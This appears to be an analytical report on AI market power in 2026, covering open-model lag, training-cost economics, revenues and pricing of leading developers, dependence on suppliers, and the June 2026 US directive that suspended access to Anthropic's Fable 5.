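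It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that, on one widely used index, the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. DeepSeek's publication of R1 in January 2025 helps reconcile these findings, because the lag shrinks when measured from the month before R1 but grows when measured from its release.

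### Models the leaders have not released

All these measurements start when a developer releases a model to the public, but the developer has it earlier. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before its public release of Fable. If an open model matches Fable four months after that release, it is nearly eight months behind what Anthropic had internally. The followers also hold models back while they test them, so the real difference between the laboratories may be smaller, but a hospital or government that relies on downloadable models would still get the capability nearly eight months after Anthropic did.

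CAISI's tests suggest that comparing models by public release date can understate the leaders' advantage. The tests included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. In a test of building working attacks on a web browser's software, Mythos Preview reached 57 per cent of the possible goals. GPT-5.5, the better of the two public American models in the comparison, reached 41 per cent, and GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent. However, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's other cybersecurity test.

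If a leading company stopped releasing its best models, published figures for the lag between open and closed models would become misleading. Open models would catch up with the closed models still on sale, so the measured lag would shrink towards zero while the true lag grew. A company trying to use a hardware lead to gain power might withhold its models in this way, so a short measured lag is least reliable as evidence in the case that people worry about most.

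### What a constant lag can hide

A lag in months is not a gap in capability. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year and a follower reaches the same level L years later, the leader is ahead by:

gap = G^L

At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, a four-month lag puts followers behind the leader by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If progress ran ten times as fast, the leader would make ten years of progress at the recent pace in a single year, which is a 10^10-fold gain.

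| Pace of progress | G | Gap at four months | Gap at eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 10 | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Three times as fast | 10³ | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 10¹⁰ | about 2,150-fold | about 4.6 million-fold |

These gaps are in effective compute, and the gaps in performance are smaller. Under the scaling law that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use, a 2.2-fold gap leaves the follower's model with about 13 per cent more removable loss than the leader's, and a 2,150-fold gap leaves it with more than three times as much. If progress ran ten times as fast, the follower would have to catch up in 12 days to keep the gap at 2.2-fold.

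The formula assumes that followers keep taking the same time to catch up, but they might not. Like leaders, followers could use AI to speed up their research, although with older models and probably fewer chips. Cloutier and colleagues find that catch-up times have roughly halved with each major change in what models do, from answering questions to reasoning to working as agents. Open models needed eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, and five to six months to match the first good agents.

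The leaders sped up more, however. OpenAI and Anthropic went from releasing a model every 120 days to one every 51 days. In the time it took open models to catch up, they released about two models in the reasoning period and three or four in the agent period. Each release may be a smaller step than before, so this proves little by itself. But it supports thezvi's remark that although Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "the months are denser now".

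A gap in effective compute also matters less to users whose needs stay the same. According to @IT, the analyst firm RedMonk argues that most buyers need a model that is good enough, and suggests the closed models of November 2025 as a possible standard. RedMonk estimates that open models reached that standard between April and July 2026. On that estimate, a company that wanted an open coding assistant of that quality waited five to eight months and can now keep using it indefinitely.

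### Who can run an open model

Publishing a model's weights helps only people with the hardware to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming GPU, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 7.5 months on three measures, including a science test, but just over 12 months on LMArena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Small models often do better on tests than in use, so Epoch AI warned that the practical lag might be somewhat longer.

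The calculation depends on memory. The card had 32 gigabytes, enough for about 40 billion weights if the user stores each at reduced precision and keeps the text to 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models write much more text, and the card has to hold intermediate results for all of it. At 20,000 tokens, it has room for only about 25 billion weights.

Newer evidence suggests that small models have fallen further behind. In August 2025, the best model that could run on a single gaming graphics card scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 69 for GPT-5. In late November 2026, two of the better models that people can often run at home scored 20, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis made its index harder between the two comparisons, so they don't show how many months small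 models lag. But the estimate that home users are 6 to 12 months behind is probably out of date.

The largest open models are far too big for a home computer. Just to hold Kimi K3's weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes, would require the memory of 20 H100s. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. Renting 64 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $1.1 million a year. Many companies and almost any government can afford that, but serving a whole population would require many such clusters, and a few companies own most of the chips. Users of large open models therefore still need a cloud company, although they can choose between several.

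### Whether the supply of open models will last

The supply of leading open models depends heavily on China. RedMonk found in September 2026 that nearly all of the largest and best ones were Chinese, with a few American exceptions such as Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new modified models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Some organisations can't use Chinese models for compliance or reputational reasons, so their lag behind the leaders is longer than the measured one.

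These companies have no obligation to keep publishing their models' weights. Meta was once the best-known source of open models, but it kept Muse Spark closed in 2026. Alibaba lets anyone use its 27-billion-weight Qwen model freely but restricts commercial use of the largest model in the same series. Its newer large model, Qwen 4, is closed. Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2. According to @IT, RedMonk found that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

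Companies that release open models have growing incentives to stop. CAISI notes that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and that investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026. That valuation is hard to justify while competitors can host its best model without sharing the income. But the Chinese government supports open models as part of its AI strategy, through measures including a state fund of about $8 billion, and Alibaba can use free models to attract customers to its cloud business. These reasons to keep models open could last for years, but they depend on decisions that users abroad can't influence.

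The American government could also interrupt the supply. In late July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and suggested that it might ban American companies from using their models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. The new limits on renting American chips abroad may have a larger effect, since they affect how good the next models are. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware estimated that the result could be a lag of up to nine months.

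Without the Chinese models, users would still have Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which by Raschka's count was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it appeared, only about three months further behind than Kimi K3. If every company stopped publishing open-weight models, people could keep the ones they had, but the lag would grow by a month every month, from four months to 16 after a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the gap in it would rise from 2.2-fold to more than 20-fold over that time, and users who needed something better would have to pay one of the leaders for it.

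## How a lead in hardware becomes market power

How much the leading developers can charge depends on what it would cost others to supply something nearly as good. If every developer can buy a better chip, all their costs fall, and competition forces them to pass most of the saving on to customers. If only one developer has the chip, it can charge slightly less than its rivals' costs and keep the difference between that price and its own lower costs. In late 2026 a few companies take most of the revenue from AI models, but their order keeps changing and they earn little or no profit. So far, claim 5, that the organisations in front set the terms and keep most of the gains, is truer of chips than of models.

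### Training costs and economies of scale

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pretraining a general model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays however many customers it has. Adapting the model to a field such as medicine adds a smaller fixed cost for each field. Running the model for customers is a fairly low variable cost. The more a developer sells, the lower its fixed cost per sale, which gives it economies of scale. It also has economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in software.

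The fixed part of the cost is large in practice. Compute took 57 to 70 per cent of total spending at each of three developers, according to a breakdown by Epoch AI reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). At Z.ai, 58 per cent of all spending in the first half of 2025 went on compute for developing models, before those models served any customers.

If training costs F, each unit of service costs c to supply and the developer sells q units, then:

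average cost = F/q + c

Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving costs $1 per unit. A firm that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, and one that sells 1 billion has an average cost of $11. The table shows how better hardware changes these costs.

| Case | Sells 10 billion units | Sells 1 billion units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hardware gain | $2.00 | $11.00 | 5.5 |
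| Training and serving costs halve for both | $1.00 | $5.50 | 5.5 |
| Serving cost halves, but both still spend $10 billion on training | $1.50 | $10.50 | 7 |
| Both costs halve for the larger firm only | $1.00 | $11.00 | 11 |

The third case is closest to what leading developers do, since they spend their savings on bigger models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the industry, in which the unit cost of compute is falling but use is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising. The smaller firm gains little from the cheaper hardware because training makes up nearly all of its average cost.

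The table omits the smaller firm's option to wait. If it can copy or distil a slightly older model for $1 billion instead of $10 billion, its average cost before the hardware gain is $2, the same as the larger firm's. The smaller firm is then selling an older model, so the larger firm keeps its advantage only as long as customers will pay extra for the newest one. Economies of scale are therefore strongest in work where a lag of a few months matters most.

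Fixed costs also limit how many firms a market can support. At a price of $3, a firm in the example has to sell 5 billion units to recover its training costs, so a market of 20 billion units has room for four firms. If training costs double, the market has room for only two, unless it grows as well. Korinek and Vipra see a growing tendency towards *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They also expect the market to grow as models improve, and think it is unclear whether the market or training costs will grow faster.

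The leading AI companies can raise the money for more compute. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The cost of entry therefore deters newcomers more than it slows the companies already in the market.

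### How a cost advantage becomes profit

When several firms sell the same thing at the same cost, each can win customers by slightly undercutting the others. This pushes the price close to the cost of serving one more customer, which economists call Bertrand competition. In the example, the price would fall to $1 and no firm would recover its training costs. If every firm got the same hardware improvement, the price would fall further, to 50 cents.

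Suppose one firm's serving cost falls to 50 cents per unit while its rivals' stays at $1. It can charge 99 cents and take every customer. The customers save a cent, and the firm earns 49 cents. With this kind of market power, prices still fall, but by less than they could, so falling prices are poor evidence that customers are getting most of the benefit of better hardware.

A firm with no close rivals can charge more. How much more follows from Lerner's rule, which Lehr and Restrepo (2025) extend to AI companies with social aims:

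(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of serving one more unit, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is 2, the most profitable price is twice the serving cost. If customers have good alternatives and ε is 5, the most profitable price is only 1.25 times the serving cost. At an elasticity of 2, a monopolist whose serving cost fell from $1 to 50 cents would cut its price from $2 to $1, so its customers would gain from the better hardware but still pay twice the serving cost.

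### Whether the market could tip

A market *tips* when one firm's lead starts to reinforce itself. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many entrants lost money for years until only one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits. Economies of scale, network effects, user data, and customers' habits all helped the winners.

AI models have similar economies of scale, and their users have similar habits. But network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else joins. User data improve the models but aren't the main source of progress. Korinek and Vipra cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that such data can even favour the firm that is behind, if each extra piece of data is much less useful than the one before.

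Korinek and Vipra also point to the software feedback loop described earlier, which the platforms lacked. A developer that uses its best models to build the next one faster may pull further and further ahead. A temporary lead in chips would matter most in this loop. They say the loop could also turn economic concentration into an unprecedented accumulation of power.

Their own evidence from 2024, however, suggested that competition was increasing. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's best model had only a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's in such a comparison. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given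 amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

Prices that low could reflect lasting competition or a price war that will force weaker firms out. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports that developers were offering discounts of up to 75 per cent in mid-2026, and interprets this as a bet that the survivors will later earn monopoly profits. Some firms had already dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals. If prices rise after the weaker firms leave, and no new firms replace them, the price war will have led to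 market power.

### When one company owns several layers

*Vertical integration* means one company controls several layers of supply, through ownership or exclusive contracts. Google is the fullest example, because it designs chips, runs a cloud, develops models and puts them into Gmail and its other products.

Integration can lower prices. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1 to provide, and separate chip, cloud and model companies each add a 50 per cent markup. The customer pays about $3.38. A company that owns all three layers and adds the markup once can charge $1.50. But an independent developer that rents from the same cloud pays $2.25, so the integrated company can undercut it and still make a profit. An integrated company can also refuse to supply its rivals, or favour its own products where it controls the route to customers.

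Anthropic depends on companies that could do this. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and compete with it, and they can see its prices and contract terms.

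Sharma (2026) reports in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $28.7 billion in similar paper gains. An investor with that much at stake has little reason to ruin Anthropic, but also less reason to compete hard against it. Sharma argues that the holdings create only an appearance of competition.

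Anthropic has reduced the risk by spreading its business across several companies. It has agreed to spend about $121 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO* (2026). It also sells through Microsoft. No single cloud company can shut it down as easily as Microsoft could have shut down OpenAI when Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. Few smaller developers could get three large cloud companies to compete for their business.

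The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, also sees the main danger among the suppliers to AI developers. In August 2026 he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" but worried that monopolies in chips, energy and construction could squeeze those developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

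### Revenues, prices and margins in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the money customers pay for models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what those two earn. Open-weight models are only four to eight months behind, but they have done little to change this. Revenue understates their use, however, because anyone can run them without paying the developer.

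| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | over $8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Latest revenue, as a yearly rate | about $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | about $50 billion (October 2026) |

In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, but Anthropic caught up in less than a year, even though OpenAI had the best-known product and a large early lead. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from Reuters, and OpenAI's come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on leaked accounts. Anthropic may not be far ahead, because it counts sales through partners in full. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be about $70 billion on the same basis.

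OpenAI's growth has also slowed. The Paypers reported in November that OpenAI expected its annual revenue rate to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, but Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the rate at about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes that growth has stalled. Google, meanwhile, regained the lead in October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index, though only selected users could try the model. The market therefore has at least three leading sellers, and none has kept a secure lead.

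Profits are small for companies of this size. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) says the company's operating margin fell from 8 to −3 per cent because of higher compute costs. But the third-quarter results also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, again a margin of roughly 8 per cent.

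Compute is still Anthropic's largest cost, but it fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated the company's gross margin, which leaves out most of the cost of developing new models, at about 44 per cent. That would mean Anthropic charges nearly 1.8 times what its service costs to supply. Its prices were close to that cost in 2024, so it has probably gained some pricing power, but it spends most of the proceeds on its next models.

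Customers could take that power away. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time. But by September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. That is strong evidence that they value the product, but little evidence of whether they would stay if a rival offered the same quality for less.

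OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again. Open-weight models can replace these more easily than OpenAI's other models, so one would expect competition to be strongest there.

Some of the gains from scarce AI go to chip owners instead of developers. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long contracts. GPU rental prices had also risen about 30 per cent earlier in the year. Together, these suggest that chip owners have considerable pricing power while supply is tight. Tight supply also favours developers that own their chips or reserved them early.

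### Rival forecasts, and what would support each

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. The last column of the table below adds the signs we would expect if the market were heading towards each future.

| Future | Models interchangeable? | Cost of entry | Who gains most | Evidence to look for |
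|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications | Modestly funded newcomers match the leaders |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure | A few giants sell at similar, low prices |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Firms with unique data in one field | Different small developers lead in different fields |
| Big AI | No | High | Leading developers and big technology companies | Leaders raise prices and keep their customers |

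Gahntz named the first future after off-patent medicines, and the second after a type of crude oil that is the same whoever pumps it but expensive to drill for. He expects chip and compute suppliers to do well in all four futures, but argues that only Big AI would justify the high valuations of the leading developers. Judging by those valuations, investors became less sure of Big AI during the autumn. In early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. A month later most discussions valued it at around $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, though some of that fall reflected a wider drop in the stock market.

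In late 2026 the market for routine work looks most like Brent Crude AI, with a few rich sellers cutting prices on similar models, while the market for the hardest work looks more like Big AI. Better chips would move both markets towards Generic AI if everyone could buy them, because any given model would be cheaper to build, but towards Big AI if only one company had them.

In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, the economics writer Noah Smith gives a reason why buyers might keep paying for the best model. A bank defending its computers needs a model at least as good as the attacker's, so it has to upgrade whenever attackers get a better one. Smith expects similar arms races in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising, which are the zero-sum contests described earlier.

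His argument explains why customers would pay a lot, but not why one seller would get the money. If three developers have equally good models, the bank can make them compete on price. Smith had earlier wondered whether AI would end up as a low-margin business like airlines or solar power, and he still thinks this is possible if progress slows and rivals catch up. His forecast would gain support if banks and governments paid a growing premium for the newest model even after a rival had matched it, or while older models got steadily cheaper. The lag of six to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity makes such a premium plausible.

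Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The comparison is reasonable in scale. According to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*, American railways took 2.24 per cent of national income a year between 1870 and 1890, and one economist expects data centres to take 3.63 per cent between 2025 and 2032. Railway building went through financial panics in 1873 and 1893, and the era became known for its trusts, alliances of businessmen that charged monopoly prices.

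AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the large cloud companies are likely to gain in the long run, partly because they have other income to live on while smaller developers run out of money. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for computing and equipment over the next 12 months, and many of its contracts oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It had $132 billion in cash before its share sale, so it could survive a bad year. In a crash, a smaller developer with similar contracts might have to sell itself to its cloud provider.

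But the big technology companies are under financial strain too. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year before. All except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in. A severe crash might leave them without enough cash to buy other companies, and it would wipe out their paper gains on shares in AI developers.

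After some earlier booms, other people used what the builders left behind. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this is less likely with AI, because the owners of the infrastructure are better placed to charge for what others do with it. It mentions open-weight models as a possible exception, since they would outlast the companies that made them. Used chips might also help, because in a crash the world's stock would grow more slowly and old chips would matter for longer. Wheeler's forecast would look right if hyperscalers bought most of the failed developers and data centres, and wrong if new owners got them cheaply.

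Interviewed for Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, by contrast, described a crash as a chance for reform, provided that lawmakers prepare before it comes. He argued that a crash was plausible because revenues were in the tens of billions of dollars while investment was in the trillions. Revenue has since grown faster than investment, so his argument is weaker than it was in April, although the gap in dollars is still huge.

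Gans puts less weight on who has the best model. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a summary of his research that he had Claude write and then published, distinguishes the markets for training data, for the data a model needs in daily use, and for the predictions it produces. A newcomer that gets its product to users can improve it quickly by learning from how they use it, but reaching them is hard when an established company controls the platform. A worse model built into software people already use may therefore beat a better one outside it. If so, market shares should follow the ownership of phones, office software and clouds more closely than the quality of models. Anthropic's reliance on its rivals' clouds fits this prediction, but Meta fits it badly, because it owns some of the world's largest platforms and Smith still counted it among the companies that could not keep up.

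### Who gains from cheap AI, and who from scarce AI

Buyers gain when AI is cheap, and in the past the users of a technology often gained more than its makers. According to Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of American factory machinery in 1899 and almost 80 per cent three decades later, and the yearly growth of manufacturing productivity rose from 1.5 to 5.1 per cent over roughly the same period. But a factory owned its motors, whereas most users of the best AI have to keep paying its developer.

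Cheap AI could also make the industries that use it more competitive, even as the companies that supply it gain market power. Firooz (2026), in a draft for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, predicts that concentration in the industries using AI will probably fall if adoption rises, because new and smaller firms will take market share from established ones. ICLE's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* likewise finds that AI makes it easier for small firms to enter many markets, even if few companies develop the models.

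When part of the AI supply chain is scarce, the companies that own it profit from the shortage. When chips are short, Nvidia, memory makers and cloud companies gain, while model developers pay more. In 2025, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, an amount larger than OpenAI's entire revenue. When good models are scarce, the developers gain. Some of that money pays for research, and *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) argues that warnings about large firms stifling innovation are mostly wrong. If Jamison is right, customers may pay high prices now but get better models later.

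AI's effects on wages and national income depend on its price and where its owners live. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a foreign supplier. Firms adopt AI when it lowers their own costs, without counting the wages that displaced workers lose or the fees that leave the country. If the supplier has market power, the country as a whole can end up poorer.

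For a simpler example, suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can also do, and she could earn only $60 elsewhere. If her pay stays at $100, the firm will switch to AI at any fee below that.

| Fee paid abroad | Firm saves | Worker loses | Effect on national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | $40 | +$40 |
| $50 | $50 | $40 | +$10 |
| $90 | $10 | $40 | −$30 |

The country gains only if the fee is below the $60 the worker earns in her new job. If the fee is between $60 and $100, firms still switch, but the country loses. If the worker could earn $95 elsewhere, the country would gain slightly even at a fee of $90, which is why Athey and Scott Morton emphasise helping displaced workers become productive in other sectors, such as health care and education.

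They call the worst case for workers "double harm". In the example, the worker loses her job when the supplier charges $20 for AI. If the supplier later raises the fee to $90, AI is still cheaper than her old wage, so she doesn't get the job back, but she now pays more for goods that firms make with AI. In standard models, more expensive AI often protects workers, but it doesn't here because the supplier can raise its price almost to the cost of the labour that AI has replaced.

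An AI supplier can charge firms for each use or charge them a fixed fee for access. Per-use fees raise the prices of goods, while access fees keep some firms from starting, which leaves customers with less variety. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist will typically charge both, and that if a government caps only one, the supplier will raise the other.

These losses are still small for any country. Reuters reported that nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025 were in the United States, so customers in all other countries combined paid it about $1.6 billion. But Anthropic's revenue was 13 times higher in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, so a few more years of growth could make these payments significant. They would matter most to countries that used AI to replace many workers and owned no part of its supply.

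If AI suppliers are domestically owned, their fees stay in national income but go mainly to shareholders. Anthropic's seven founders together held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Athey and Scott Morton note that their model can also describe a country with domestic AI companies whose profits do not circulate widely. In that case, an American worker who loses a job to AI and owns no shares in AI companies is in much the same position as a worker in a country that imports AI.

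## How users and states become dependent, and what happens when access is cut

An AI supplier has power over a business when it can withdraw something the business can't soon replace, and heavy use alone doesn't give it that power. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and users everywhere lost access for about 19 days to the one that had been released publicly. The case is a mild test of whether others can do without what the leaders supply, which is part of claim 4, because the public had only had the model for three days before it was withdrawn.

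### When reliance becomes dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over smaller countries. Trade benefits both sides, but either side can threaten to stop it. The threat is stronger if the other side gains a lot from the trade and would find it slow and painful to adjust to losing it. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Ending the trade would therefore have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Bulgaria's government knew this, so Germany could benefit from its position without stopping any shipments.

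Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the theory for networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International payments, for example, depend on messages that banks send through SWIFT, a Belgian company. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Farrell and Newman call this the *chokepoint effect*, where a state with authority over a hub can shut others out of the network. They also describe a *panopticon effect*, where the state uses the hub to watch what passes through it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that advanced AI now fits this pattern, with a few companies' models and cloud services as the hubs.

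Hirschman explains one country's power over another by how much they trade, whereas Farrell and Newman explain it by who has authority over the hub of a network. A country that spends very little on American AI could therefore still be vulnerable if its hospitals or cyber defences relied on it.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds secrecy and the lack of effective review to the conditions that make a supplier's position dangerous. These two conditions leave users unable to prepare for a cut-off or contest it, though they don't in themselves make it more expensive.

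### What a cut-off costs

A simple formula captures Hirschman's two factors, the gain from the relationship and the time needed to adjust:

loss = (v − b) × d

Here v is what the model is worth to the user each day, b is what a fallback is worth each day, and d is the number of days until the user has an equally good replacement or regains access.

Suppose a firm gains $1 million a day from a frontier model and needs 20 days to switch to another that is just as good. A cut-off would cost it $20 million, or $4 million if it had a fallback that kept 80 per cent of the value during the switch. These losses are roughly the most the firm would give up, in higher prices or other concessions, to avoid the cut-off, so the fallback removes four-fifths of the supplier's leverage.

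The fallback has to be ready, however. If the firm's engineers need two days to connect it, the loss rises to $5.6 million.

A fallback also becomes less adequate as the best model improves. Suppose a new version is worth $2 million a day while the fallback is still worth $800,000. The firm is better off every day that the service continues, but a 20-day cut-off would now cost it $24 million, six times as much as before. An exclusive lead in hardware could increase dependence by making the leader's model more valuable than the alternatives, even if nobody lost anything they already had.

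The calculation changes again if many firms lose the same supplier on the same day. Suppose 100 identical firms all planned to switch to a model from one of the supplier's rivals, but the rivals have spare computing capacity for only 25 of them.

| Case | Firms with a working fallback | Days to switch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm loses access | 1 | 20 | $4 million |
| 100 firms, enough spare capacity for all | 100 | 20 | $400 million |
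| 100 firms, spare capacity for 25 | 25 | 20 | $1.6 billion |
| As above, and switching takes twice as long | 25 | 40 | $3.2 billion |

Switching could well take longer in a general cut-off, because every firm would want the same specialists and scarce chips at once. In the last case, the average firm loses $32 million, eight times what it had planned for. No firm could have discovered this by testing its own fallback, because the fallback would have worked when other firms weren't switching too.

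A firm can avoid the queue by running an open-weight model on its own hardware or by switching to an older model from the same supplier. The older model avoids the queue because it can run on the chips that ran the withdrawn one. In June 2026 most of Anthropic's customers could switch to an older model.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use, and anyone could buy it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for cyberdefence.

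Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

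The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, as Anthropic told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

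The two sides disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic replied that the method unlocked only routine defensive work. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

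*Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, pointed out that this defence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier warnings about how powerful the model was. The two are compatible if the model was dangerous but this method did not give access to its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's account has some outside support, since *The New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

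Whoever was right about the flaw, a government decided to cut access, and the company resisted. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its customers, but these did not protect them from losing access. Even a customer who trusted Anthropic completely was exposed to decisions in Washington and, indirectly, to a report from Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor, supplier and rival. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with officials, but one source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion.

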